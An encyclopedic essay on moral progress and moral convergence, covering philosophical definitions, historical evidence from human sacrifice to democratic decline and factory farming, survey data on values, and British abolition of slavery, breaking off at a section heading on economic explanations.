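# Moral progress and whether moral reasoning converges

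## What moral progress and convergence mean

Moral progress is moral improvement in people's beliefs, motives, actions or institutions. Moral views converge when they start out different and move towards the same view, whether or not that view is correct. Many societies that once accepted slavery, judicial torture and the legal subjection of women now condemn all three. Some people infer that moral reasoning, given time, leads people towards shared and better views. Others attribute these changes to power, wealth, conformity or chance.

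American opinion on marriage between Black and White people is a well-measured example. When Gallup first polled US adults about it in 1958, 4% approved. The Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide in 1967, and a year later approval stood at 20%. It reached a majority only in 1997 and 94% in 2021, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). The views of White and non-White adults also converged, from 17% and 56% approval in 1968 to 93% and 96% in 2021.

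Young people replacing their elders cannot account for all of this. In 1991, approval was no higher than 64% in any age group. By 2021, 91% of Americans aged 50 or over approved, and everyone in that group had been at least 20 in 1991. Immigration and differences in who survived could explain a little of the rise, but many people must have changed their minds.

### The inference in five steps

People often conclude from changes like this one that moral reasoning will keep leading humanity to better and more widely shared views. That conclusion depends on five claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

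1. Moral views changed. This would be false if people had altered only what they tell pollsters, or if the pollsters had altered the question. In 1965 Gallup asked whether interracial marriage should be a crime, and in 1968 whether people approved of it. The answers look contradictory, and Gallup explains that the two questions measure different things.
2. They changed for the better. A critic could argue that the earlier view was right, or that the later one looks better only because it is ours. A character in the online essay *Whither Moral Progress?* points out that someone who measures the past by its distance from the present will see steady improvement even in a random walk.
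3. Reasoning was a main cause. This fails if wealth, law or the wish to fit in would have produced the same change without anyone's arguments. Polls alone cannot decide the matter. A court ruling followed by thirty years of slowly rising approval fits a story about persuasion and also a story about habit.
4. Reasoning has this effect whatever the starting point. The counterexample would be people who know the same facts, make no mistakes and still reason their way to different moral views.
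5. Reasoning will go on having this effect. It may not, if its past success depended on conditions that will lapse or that the remaining problems lack. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term future, offers an example: mistreated groups of people won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading, and chickens can do none of these.

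Someone can accept that Americans reasoned their way to a better view of marriage and still doubt that people raised with quite different convictions would reach the same view. For reasons like this, Forethought treats past moral progress as weak evidence of future convergence at best.

### Definitions and types of moral progress

A claim of moral progress means that a later state is morally better than an earlier one, whether or not the later one is good. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) stresses this to answer the suspicion that the idea of moral progress is mere self-congratulation. A person can count women's right to vote as moral progress and still think the present is full of injustice.

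In *Is There Progress in Morality?* (2002), the philosopher Dale Jamieson began from what he called the naive conception, on which moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. This conception doesn't require a ranking of every possible society. We may know that A is better than B without knowing where C ranks, and still say that the move from B to A was progress. Jamieson added that the two states must stand in the right causal relation. He thought that "we cannot simply breed our way to moral progress", so it would not be enough to add one slightly happy person while everyone else stayed exactly as happy as before.

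The naive conception of moral progress is hard to apply because it depends on the word "better". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, it works well for someone who has a single fixed principle of right action or a stable set of virtues, but few philosophers now think any one theory can measure moral progress. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, imagine a Latin American government that moves a people out of the Amazon forest to mine gold or drill for oil. The country's welfare may rise while a unique way of life disappears. Without a common measure for the gain and the loss, we can't use the naive conception to judge whether the change is progress. Jamieson responded by listing changes that would count as improvements under many ethical theories, including the abolition of war and slavery, the reduction of poverty, the extension of liberty and respect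 for animals. He conceded that the list is hard to defend against the charge of ethnocentrism.

Michele Moody-Adams's *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999) explains moral progress without ranking whole states of affairs. On her account, progress in belief is a deeper grasp of moral concepts that people already have, and progress in practices is putting that grasp into behaviour or institutions. For instance, people who thought of equality as a relation among men come to see that it also holds between men and women. *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, a post on Justice Everywhere, disputes the idea that changes in practice put into effect insights people had already gained. The marriage polls give that doubt some support, because the law changed before most Americans' beliefs did, but the campaigners and judges who changed the law may already have had the insight.

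In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think Moody-Adams mistook one type of moral progress for the whole. They start by collecting changes that nearly everyone in a broadly liberal society regards as improvements, then sort them into a provisional list of ten types.

| Type of progress | Example |
|---|---|
| Better compliance with valid norms | More people refrain from killing strangers because they think it wrong |
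| Better moral concepts | The concept of sexual harassment |
| Better understanding of the virtues | Honour no longer demands violence in reply to an insult |
| Better moral motivation | Sympathy reaches beyond family and group |
| Better moral reasoning | Medical ethics weighs patients' autonomy as well as their good |
| Proper demoralisation (people rightly stop condemning something) | Lending at interest, interracial marriage |
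| Proper moralisation (people rightly start condemning something) | Duelling, torture, forced sex within marriage |
| Better understanding of moral standing and status | Recognition of Africans as moral equals during the campaign against slavery |
| Better understanding of what morality is | Moral claims no longer depend on a power to help or harm others |
| Better understanding of justice | Duties of justice to future generations |

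A society can make one kind of moral progress without making another. People in Western societies accept more readily than they did some decades ago that animals' interests matter, and many find factory farming hard to justify. Most of them still eat its products, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that their understanding has improved but their motivation has not. Conduct has arguably got worse, since factory farming did not exist in 1900 and Forethought puts its toll by 2025 at over 70 billion land animals. Musschenga and Meynen divide morality into beliefs, motives, behaviour and institutions, and assume that progress will bring change in all four. The treatment of animals is evidence against that assumption, because the change in belief has so far brought little change in what people eat.

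Many writers picture moral progress as the growth of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts morally. Buchanan and Powell regard this growth as an important type of progress, possibly the most important, but deny that it is always progress. For example, people who believe a sacred object has interests have widened the circle by mistake, and if they sacrifice the interests of living people to it, it would be better to narrow the circle again. The acceptance of interracial marriage also fits the picture only in part, because people can stop condemning an act without admitting new beings to the circle.

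Buchanan and Powell reserve the phrase "moral progress in the robust sense" for change that involves moral capacities, such as the ability to follow moral arguments or to act from moral motives. Homicide in Europe fell roughly fiftyfold over five and a half centuries, and some scholars credit mainly stronger states, which punished killers, and growing markets, which rewarded peaceful dealing. If those scholars are right, Buchanan and Powell argue, the early fall made the world morally better without anyone exercising or improving a moral capacity. They treat the Roman emperor Caracalla's grant of citizenship to free men across the empire in 212 the same way, if he made it only to raise taxes or recruit soldiers.

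The broader sense is safer for the five-step inference. Defining moral progress as requiring people to have used or improved their moral powers already assumes much of the claim that reasoning was a main cause, and that claim needs its own evidence.

### Kinds of convergence

People's moral views can converge without becoming more accurate. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Forethought uses this episode to show how pressure to conform outwardly can eventually change what people believe. Such pressure would have worked equally well in favour of a bad rule, so convergence alone is not evidence that moral views are getting closer to the truth.

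People can also believe they should do something without being motivated to do it. Many, for example, believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. Forethought therefore requires that most people with power converge, that the view they converge on is accurate, and that it motivates them to act. The motivation must be to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better, does not have this motivation.

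Reflective equilibrium, an idea the political philosopher John Rawls made central to ethics, is a state in which a person's judgments and principles fit together after the person has adjusted each to the other. In the "wide" version that Rawls favoured, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant background theories. Any judgment can be revised, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person may end up with a radically different outlook.

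Intrapersonal convergence concerns whether one person's reflection has only one possible outcome. Interpersonal convergence concerns whether different people's reflection ends in the same place. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) give a reason to doubt that people who end up with different views must have started with different views, and they test that reason with a computer model.

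Suppose two people believe that society should maximise average well-being, then meet an argument that eugenics would do so and find that conclusion repugnant. Each can keep the principle and ignore the intuition, set the case aside for later, change the principle, or accept a looser fit between principle and cases. The method permits all four responses, so neither person makes a mistake if one overrides the intuition and the other rewrites the principle. But they will then approach the next hard case with different principles, and their views may never converge again. If this happens often, it is a problem for the claim that reasoning brings people together from any starting point, because reasoning can fail to do so even for people who start from the same principle.

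### Realism and anti-realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, moral progress in belief is a kind of discovery, and convergence is accurate when people come to agree on those truths. Realism does not imply that people will discover them, or that they will care about them if they do.

Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of attitudes and practices. They can still judge some moral codes better than others, for example by how well they solve the problems of living together or by whether people would endorse them after reflection. But they cannot explain convergence by appealing to independent moral truths.

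Philosophers disagree about whether claiming that there is moral progress commits someone to moral realism. Musschenga and Meynen report that some think it does, by analogy with science, where a theory progresses by describing reality better. Jamieson rejected realism but still gave a qualified yes to the question in his title. In *The Concept of Moral Progress*, Frauke Albersmeier (2022) observes that anti-realists typically accept that the appearance of progress challenges their view, then look for other ways to explain that appearance. The five-step inference can be used without settling this disagreement, as long as whoever uses it can say what "better" means.

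### Enlightenment theories of progress

The Marquis de Condorcet wrote an optimistic history of the human mind while hiding from arrest during the Terror of the French Revolution. He believed that reason improves humanity, and that scientific discovery and political freedom strengthen each other and make people better off over the long run. He thought even war and conquest could contribute to later improvement by uniting scattered peoples.

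G.W.F. Hegel went further and argued that progress is necessary. In his philosophy, history is the process by which Spirit, whose essence is freedom, comes to know itself and takes shape in political institutions. He traced this process from the despotisms of the East through Greece and Rome to the Germanic world, ending with the constitutional monarchy of Prussia. On this view, whatever caused past progress will keep working, because the direction of history guarantees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers of progress now accept this metaphysics and that many criticise its Eurocentrism.

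Some scholars read Immanuel Kant, who wrote before Hegel, as another believer in a fixed destination, because he referred to a "hidden plan of nature". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a different reading, on which people should act as if nature had such a plan, so that hope and responsible action make sense. On this reading, progress is possible but not guaranteed. It depends on institutions, on the human capacity to reason, and on what Kant called "unsocial sociability", the conflict between our wish to dominate others and our need for their company, which pushes us to discipline our passions. Kant thought that republics governed by law would be reluctant to fight, because the citizens who must consent to a war also bear its burdens, and that peace among them would allow reason to develop.

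Political theorists largely stopped believing in progress during the twentieth century. In *On Progress*, Daniel Wilkinson (2025) attributes this partly to the horrors of that century and partly to the use of the idea to justify colonial rule and totalitarian violence. The philosophers who have recently revived the idea mostly defend a version closer to Kant's, in which progress is possible, local and reversible, with no fixed end.

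## What the historical record shows

Gallup tracked American views of interracial marriage for six decades. No comparable surveys exist for most of history, so historians infer moral views and conduct from laws, court records, religious texts and graves. They can often tell from this evidence whether a practice existed, but seldom how common it was. Even a law against a practice can be ambiguous, because it may mean that many people were still doing it.

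| Period | Main evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 1200 | Laws, inscriptions, chronicles, burials | Whether a practice existed and whether rulers allowed it |
| 1200 to 1800 | Court and coroners' records, mostly from Western Europe | Local homicide rates, dates of legal reforms |
| 1800 to 1945 | National statistics, statutes, election records | Trends within countries that kept records |
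| Since 1945 | Surveys, international statistics, expert ratings | Trends across most countries, with some reliance on experts' judgement |

### Human sacrifice and infanticide

*Was There Ever an Axial Age?*, by Whitehouse, François and colleagues, reports that human sacrifice occurred in fewer than 10% of small-scale societies, in over 80% of mid-sized ones such as complex chiefdoms and early kingdoms, and in few very large ones. The paper draws on Seshat, a databank in which researchers code features of past societies, such as whether they had written laws, for comparison. The figures come from then unpublished research, and the first may be too low because small societies without writing leave fewer traces of sacrifice. Even so, sacrifice seems to have become more common as kings and hierarchies arose, and rarer again in the largest states, which doesn't fit a story of steady improvement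 from savage beginnings.

After Hannibal defeated them at Cannae in 216 BCE, the Romans buried two Gauls and two Greeks alive. Their Senate banned human sacrifice in 97 BCE. The practice lasted in central Mexico until the Spanish conquest of 1521.

Infanticide is harder to trace. Greek and Roman parents could lawfully abandon unwanted newborns, and Aristotle recommended a law against rearing deformed children. The emperor Valentinian I made killing an infant a capital crime in 374 CE. But nobody counted the victims before or after, so the change in conduct before modern times is mostly guesswork. In eighteenth-century Europe, parents still left infants in large numbers at foundling hospitals, where many died.

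### The Axial Age

In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Jaspers argued that between about 800 and 200 BCE, thinkers in China, India, Persia, Israel and Greece began to teach universal ethics in place of inherited custom. He called this period the Axial Age and believed the main centres had developed independently. If he was right, people with little contact reasoned their way to similar principles at about the same time, which would be strong evidence that moral reasoning converges.

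Mullins, Hoyer and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with Seshat in *A Systematic Assessment of “Axial Age” Proposals Using Global Comparative Historical Evidence*. They broke it down into twelve features that historians can look for, including a formal legal code, limits on the ruler's power, and moral rules that bind rulers as well as commoners. For Jaspers's five regions and five others (Egypt, Turkey, Italy, Cambodia and Japan), they recorded which features were present in each century over five millennia.

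Many of the features appeared hundreds or thousands of years too early. Egyptians already held that everyone, from farmers to pharaohs, should live a just life, and the Hittites of Bronze Age Anatolia had a formal legal code. The features also didn't arrive together, and they didn't always last. Italy had limits on its rulers before Greek philosophy became popular there, and its government grew more autocratic as the population became Christian. In Japan, Buddhism spread without ending the belief that the emperor was divine.

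The evidence also counts against Jaspers's claim that the axial cultures developed independently. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that archaeologists have since found signs of sustained contact across the eastern Mediterranean and the Near East, and that Greek, Jewish and Persian thought all owed much to older neighbours. They answer the question in their title with "sort of", because they think axial features mark a stage that societies tend to reach as they grow large and complex, whatever the century. The Inca empire does not fit this view well, since it was large and centralised but had hardly any of the features.

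Seshat's yes-or-no coding has limits too, because it can record that a society had moral rules but not how deeply anyone had thought about them, which mattered most to Jaspers. The database is therefore strong evidence against a single age of moral discovery, but weaker evidence against the looser claim that universal ethical teaching became more widespread over the last three thousand years.

Universal doctrines also coexisted with very unequal treatment. Christian writers in the later Roman and Byzantine empires held that anyone could be saved, but also quoted the Bible to argue that women and slaves were inferior. Buddhist and Islamic states kept slaves as well. Some moral agreement is probably older than these doctrines. Whitehouse and colleagues cite a comparison of 60 societies whose members commonly approved of the same seven kinds of conduct, including helping kin, returning favours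 and dividing resources fairly. The seven also included deferring to superiors, so this shared morality could support a hierarchy as easily as undermine it.

### Torture, punishment and homicide

Roman courts tortured slaves to obtain testimony. In much of continental Europe from the thirteenth century, judges needed two eyewitnesses or a confession to convict someone of a capital crime, and they could order torture to get the confession. Prussia abolished judicial torture in 1754 and Austria in 1776. France abolished the use of torture to extract confessions in 1780, and most other European states had dropped judicial torture by the early nineteenth century.

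Cruel punishment declined unevenly. English law had about 50 capital offences in 1688 and more than 200 by the early nineteenth century, many of them minor property crimes. Parliament then cut the list to a handful by 1861. Someone judging from the statute book in 1800 would have concluded that England was getting harsher, although juries and judges often spared people whom the law condemned.

Torture continued after courts stopped using it. A United Nations convention has banned it since 1987, but police and soldiers in many countries still practise it. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 33 countries where torture was getting substantially worse in 2025. The report comes from V-Dem, a project based in Sweden in which more than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate political conditions around the world.

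Historians estimate Europe's roughly fiftyfold fall in homicide by counting killings in coroners' and court records and dividing by the likely population. Both numbers are uncertain for the Middle Ages because many records have disappeared and town populations are often informed guesses. Modern surgeons also save people whose wounds would once have killed them, which lowers the homicide rate without making anyone less violent. These problems could easily double or halve an estimate, but they are unlikely to account for a fiftyfold difference.

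Homicide has not fallen everywhere, and some declines have reversed. The US homicide rate doubled between 1960 and 1980, from about 5 to 10 per 100,000 people. Worldwide, the United Nations estimated 458,000 homicides in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000, several times the rate in most of Western Europe.

### Toleration, the vote and women's legal status

In the third century BCE the Indian emperor Ashoka ordered inscriptions that urged respect for every sect. Rome legalised Christianity in 313 CE and made it the official religion in 380, after which emperors passed laws against pagans and heretics. France granted Protestants limited rights in 1598 and withdrew them in 1685. England burned its last heretic in 1612 and passed a Toleration Act in 1689, though Catholics gained nothing from it. Freedom of religion is now part of international human rights law, but the Pew Research Center found laws against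 blasphemy in 79 countries in 2019.

In 1893, New Zealand became the first self-governing country to give women the vote. Britain gave women the vote on equal terms with men in 1928, France gave women the vote in 1944, and Switzerland did so at the national level in 1971. Saudi women first voted in local elections in 2015. Some governments also took the vote away. Women with enough property could vote in New Jersey from 1776 until the state excluded them in 1807. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after it adopted a new constitution designed to disenfranchise them.

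Women's other legal rights have not expanded steadily over time. Women in ancient Egypt could own land, make contracts and go to court in their own names. A married Englishwoman in 1850 could do hardly any of this, because the law treated her and her husband as one person. Parliament gave wives full control of their property only in 1882. From 1965, French wives could take a job without their husbands' permission. In Afghanistan, the Taliban returned to power in 2021 and closed secondary schools to girls, then barred women from universities the following year.

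### Mass killing and forced labour

The Nazis took power in Berlin less than 180 years after Prussia abolished judicial torture. Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews during a war that killed at least 60 million people. Tens of millions of Chinese died in the famine of 1959 to 1961, largely because of government policy. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of more than a fifth of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979. In 1994, Rwandan extremists killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days.

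People who believe that violence has declined usually measure deaths as a share of the population at the time, and on that measure some earlier wars and conquests rival those of the twentieth century. Critics reply that a larger world population does not make six million murders any less bad. Statistics cannot settle whether the share or the total matters morally. They also give only weak support to the hope that war between great powers is over, because such wars are rare and vary greatly in size, so eighty years without one could be luck.

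Every country has now abolished legal slavery, but the International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, including 3.9 million on whom states imposed it. Researchers build such estimates from household surveys and reports by victims, and have no good historical series to compare them with. The figure therefore shows that forced labour is widespread but is little help in judging the long-run trend.

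### Democratic decline

Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies in the world at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. India accounts for most of that rise, because it has nearly 18% of the world's population and V-Dem now classifies it as an autocracy. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in the ratings for the first time in over 50 years.

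Democracy has declined from its peak, and the decline is larger when countries are weighted by population. In 2025, the unweighted average across countries was back to its 1995 level, 10% below its 2012 peak. The population-weighted average was back to its 1978 level, 30% below its 2003 peak. By the unweighted measure, every region was still more democratic than it had been 50 years earlier.

Rulers today usually leave the right to vote in place but weaken the conditions that make it meaningful. Media censorship was the most common tactic in 2025, used in 32 of the 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, however, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, thinks the present decline of democracy is much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent.

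### Factory farming

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. The total rose by about 1.85% that year, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* shows that the number has climbed for six decades. The count excludes fish, which governments report by weight.

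Not all of these animals lived on factory farms, and no regularly updated source tracks how farmers keep them. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies the moral circle, estimates that 74% of the land animals alive on farms at any moment are on factory farms, but warns that the figure is very uncertain. If the same share applied to the animals slaughtered, about 65 billion a year would come from factory farms. The true number is probably higher, because factory farms raise a large share of the chickens kept for meat. These chickens live only a few weeks, so they make up a larger part of the animals killed in a year than of those alive on a given day. Nobody has counted the total directly, but a figure of over 70 billion is plausible.

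Much of the growth came from rising populations, higher incomes and cheaper meat, and it doesn't show that people care less about animals than their grandparents did. But it matters a great deal to any overall verdict on conduct. Someone who gives animals no moral weight can see great improvement since 1800 in the spread of the vote and the decline of torture and homicide. If a chicken's suffering counts even a small fraction as much as a human's, however, people may now cause more wrongful suffering in total than ever.

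### Are societies' values converging?

Modernisation theorists predicted that societies would come to share values as they industrialised and traded with one another. The main data for testing this come from the World Values Survey, a series of interviews with people around the world that began in 1981. Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who led it for many years, emphasised wealth, arguing that people who grow up in economic security care less about obedience to the group and more about self-expression. Christian Welzel called the resulting values "emancipative", and proposed that wealth and security lead people to adopt them and then to demand democracy.

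The survey's data fit this account well in the rich West but poorly in much of the rest of the world. Between 1981 and 2022, interviewers asked 40 questions about values in all seven waves, and 406,185 people answered in the 76 countries that took part more than once. Convergence would narrow the spread of countries' average answers, measured on a common scale, but the spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions.

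Countries' views diverged most on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are ever justifiable, and on whether children should learn obedience. The spread grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience. The divergence also appears among the 18 countries that took part in at least five waves, and in a fixed group of 33 countries between the 1990s and the 2000s, which suggests that it isn't just a result of different countries joining the survey at different times.

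| Question | Richer Western country | Comparison country |
|---|---|---|
| Share naming obedience as an important quality in children, first and latest surveys | Australia: 39% to 18% | Pakistan: 32% to 49% |
| Is divorce justifiable? (0 to 1), first and latest surveys | Australia: 0.45 to 0.74 | Pakistan: 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (0 to 1), about 2000 to 2020 | Canada: 0.49 to 0.74 | Hong Kong: 0.29 to 0.44 |

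Hong Kong is evidence that wealth doesn't explain changes in values everywhere. Its income per person was about the same as Canada's in 2000, and both had roughly doubled by 2020, yet the gap between them in acceptance of homosexuality widened by half. Hong Kong also passed from British to Chinese sovereignty in 1997, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wealth. Across the whole data set, countries with similar incomes do hold similar values, but geography predicts values better than it used to, because neighbouring countries have grown more alike while the world's regions have grown more different.

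A modernisation theorist can reply that if all countries are moving towards the same view but some started earlier, the gap between them will widen before it closes. Canada and Hong Kong fit this account, since they moved in the same direction at different speeds. The widening also slowed after about 2005, and the fixed group of countries showed no significant further divergence between the 2000s and the 2010s. Other evidence counts against the reply. Pakistanis and Australians moved in opposite directions on obedience, and average support for emancipative values in Asia and Africa hardly changed over four decades. The survey's eighth wave, dated 2024 to 2026, will show whether the gap has begun to close.

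These findings concern only the questions interviewers asked. Most of the questions on which countries are diverging fastest are about sex, family and death, where religions have firm and differing teachings. Interviewers did not ask whether slavery or judicial torture is acceptable, so countries could be drawing together on those matters while moving apart on divorce.

### The belief that morality is declining

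Most people say morality is declining. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) compiles 177 survey questions, put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019, about whether other people's morality had changed. A majority reported decline on 84% of the questions, and the share reporting it was no higher at the end of the 70 years than at the start. Majorities in 59 other countries mostly agreed.

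The two psychologists then looked at what people had reported about the present. They found 107 questions that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart between 1965 and 2020, such as whether respondents had been mugged in the past year or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. About 4.5 million people had answered. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in their answers, which should have grown steadily worse if morality had fallen every decade.

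In another of their studies, participants rated how kind, honest and good people were at various dates, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave nearly the same score for 40 years before their own birth (5.05), 20 years before it (5.14) and their birth year (5.13). The score then fell to 4.96 for the year they turned 20 and 4.27 for the present. People of different ages therefore thought the decline had begun at about the time they were born.

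Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear more bad news than good about strangers, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones. Together these biases make the present look worse than the past. Consistent with this explanation, participants rated individuals they had known throughout the period as having improved morally. The biases may cause the illusion of moral decline, but the studies do not prove that they do.

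The stable answers are self-reports, so a shift in people's standards could hide a real change in behaviour. This is less of a concern for a question about mugging than for one about respect. The study also covers only everyday decency over several decades, so it cannot show whether the abolition of torture was progress. It does give a reason to distrust general impressions of moral change, including impressions of improvement. The Roman historian Livy complained of moral collapse some two thousand years ago, yet he also recorded that Romans of an earlier, supposedly better age had buried four people alive. People judge specific changes more favourably. In the older polls, 59% of Americans said that the treatment of African Americans had improved.

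The first claim in the five-step inference, that moral views changed, is therefore well established for many practices and places, though some changes were later reversed. Even if we set aside the objection that we judge the past by our own values, whether the changes add up to improvement depends on which beings count and how much. The causes are also unresolved. A king ended judicial torture in Prussia, conquerors ended human sacrifice in Mexico, and women in New Zealand won the vote after a petition with nearly 32,000 signatures. Arguments may have mattered in all three cases, but we cannot tell how much from the dates and totals.

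## The abolition of slavery as a test case

Since at least 1944, historians have debated whether Britain abolished slavery because people came to see it as wrong or because it was no longer profitable. Their debate has produced unusually good evidence about what caused a moral change, so abolition is a useful test of how much reasoning contributed to moral progress.

### From acceptance to abolition

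For most of recorded history, people in nearly every society accepted slavery, including many who thought it regrettable. Roman lawyers held that it was contrary to nature but allowed by the customs of nations. Medieval Christians and Muslims generally refused to enslave members of their own faith, but enslaved outsiders. In the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave Native Americans. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, interviewed on the podcast 80,000 Hours, says that people who opposed slavery before the eighteenth century objected to the enslavement of a particular group, not to slavery everywhere. Enslaved people rebelled and escaped throughout this period, but mostly hoped to free themselves and those close to them.

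The Quakers, a pacifist Protestant group, were the first community to oppose slavery itself. Some of them signed a protest against it in Pennsylvania in 1688, but other Quakers owned slaves, and outright opponents looked like cranks. Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, describes how Benjamin Lay burst into a Quaker meeting in the 1730s dressed as a soldier and stabbed a Bible in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice. Quakers did not decide to exclude slaveholders from membership until the 1760s and 1770s. According to Brown, their initial motive was to restore their own discipline, because they feared they had become too much like their neighbours.

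In 1783 the Quakers petitioned Parliament to end the slave trade, and Parliament quickly dismissed the idea. Four years later, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London to campaign against the trade. Most of them expected slavery itself to decline once owners could no longer buy new captives. The society circulated testimony and pictures, including a diagram of the slave ship Brookes with 454 people packed into its hold. In 1788 about 11,000 people in Manchester, a fifth of the town, signed a petition. Supporters also boycotted sugar grown by slaves, and one pamphlet warned that "if we purchase the commodity, we participate in the crime".

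The House of Commons voted by 230 to 85 in 1792 to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords blocked the measure. The French Revolution then made campaigns for human equality look dangerous, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. Slavery continued in the colonies, and a new society began to campaign for its gradual abolition in 1823. By 1833 about a fifth of British men over 15 had signed a petition. An act passed that year turned enslaved people into "apprentices", who had to keep working for their former owners until Parliament freed them fully in 1838. The owners received £20 million in compensation, about 5% of Britain's annual output, while the people they had enslaved received none.

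Britain also pressed other states to give up the slave trade, using treaties, bribes and its navy. Portugal, France and the Netherlands ended their slave trades under this pressure. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, cite an estimate that anti-slavery efforts cost British society about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. The estimate includes naval patrols, lost trade and higher sugar prices as well as the payments to owners. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, claims that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. That is too strong, since Vermont outlawed slavery in 1777 and Haiti's people freed themselves.

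In the United States, the Northern states ended slavery after the Revolution, mostly in stages, and Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808. Southern slavery survived the ban because births among enslaved people exceeded deaths, and cotton made it lucrative. Eleven Southern states seceded after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860. More than 600,000 people died in the war that followed, and the victorious North freed the slaves without paying their owners.

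### Argument and religious conviction

Philosophers and lawyers weakened the old excuses for slavery, such as the claim that captives taken in a just war owed their lives to captors who could have killed them. Brown says critics were treating this claim as a convenient fiction by the middle of the eighteenth century. He now gives such intellectual changes more weight than he did in *Moral Capital*, his 2006 book on the origins of the British movement. But he still stresses that people can hold a view without acting on it. Many Britons who learned about the slave trade were horrified and did nothing.

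As a student at Cambridge, Thomas Clarkson won a prize in 1785 for a Latin essay on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will, and the research disturbed him so much that he made abolition his life's work. Brown considers him the most important person in the English movement, and adds that Clarkson also hoped to make a name for himself. Argument seems to have persuaded him, though ambition may have helped keep him going.

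Religion gave the campaign much of its urgency. Ryrie argues that many British Protestants saw defeat in the American war as God's punishment for a national sin, and asked what that sin was. In 1783 they learned of the Zong, a slave ship whose crew had drowned about 130 captives, hoping to collect insurance. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, warned the slaving ports of Liverpool and Bristol that God would judge them as he had judged Tyre and Sidon.

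Other Christians used the same faith to defend slavery. In 1742 Jacobus Capitein, a Dutch minister who had been enslaved as a child in Africa, published a bestselling book arguing that the gospel freed souls but not bodies. He hoped this would reassure owners enough to let missionaries preach to their slaves. White Southerners later pointed out that Abraham owned slaves, that St Paul sent a runaway home and that Jesus never condemned slavery. Ryrie thinks they won the debate about the text. One abolitionist minister preached in 1860 that people should judge the Bible by the standard of freedom instead of using it to judge slavery.

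Religious feeling alone did not turn people against slavery. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", was a devout Christian who had no scruples about trading in slaves. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* reports that he came to regard this with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. The Quakers of Barbados are even better evidence. They belonged to the same church as the Quakers of Pennsylvania, but their island's whole economy rested on slavery, and they silenced their few dissenters. In Pennsylvania, where slaves were a small part of the population, Quakers could question slavery without threatening the social order.

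### Petitions, Parliament and revolt

Campaigners kept an antislavery lobby going in Britain from 1787 to 1838, but they had little control over when they would succeed. William Pitt's death in 1806 brought in a ministry that included several longtime opponents of the slave trade. It lasted only about a year, and abolition was one of the few things its members could agree on. The Reform Act of 1832 widened the franchise for reasons that had nothing to do with slavery, and the new Parliament was much more open to abolitionists.

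Brown told 80,000 Hours that someone in Nottingham who had never owned a slave gave up almost nothing by signing a petition, and that signing became a sign of virtue. Petitions kept the issue in front of politicians, but it is less clear that they pressured MPs into voting for abolition. Figueroa and Fouka found no sign that MPs' votes in 1833 depended on support for abolition in their constituencies.

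Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, ended slavery there by revolt, without needing to persuade slaveholders. They rose up in 1791 and defeated their owners, and France declared abolition throughout its colonies in 1794. Napoleon reversed this in 1802, but his army lost in Saint-Domingue, and Haiti became independent in 1804. In Britain, the revolution initially set abolition back, because reports of massacres made campaigners look naive.

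Later revolts did more to help the British campaign. In 1831 Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon in Jamaica, led a strike of some 60,000 people. Colonists took brutal revenge, and the authorities hanged Sharpe. The rising helped convince MPs that slavery endangered the colonies. However, the public's sympathy for enslaved people had grown less than the number of petition signatures suggests. Ryrie observes that the British public was angrier about the mistreatment of white missionaries than about the killing of slaves. After a revolt in Demerara in 1823, a missionary's death in prison had also caused more outrage than the deaths of 250 slaves.

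### Williams, Drescher and economic interest

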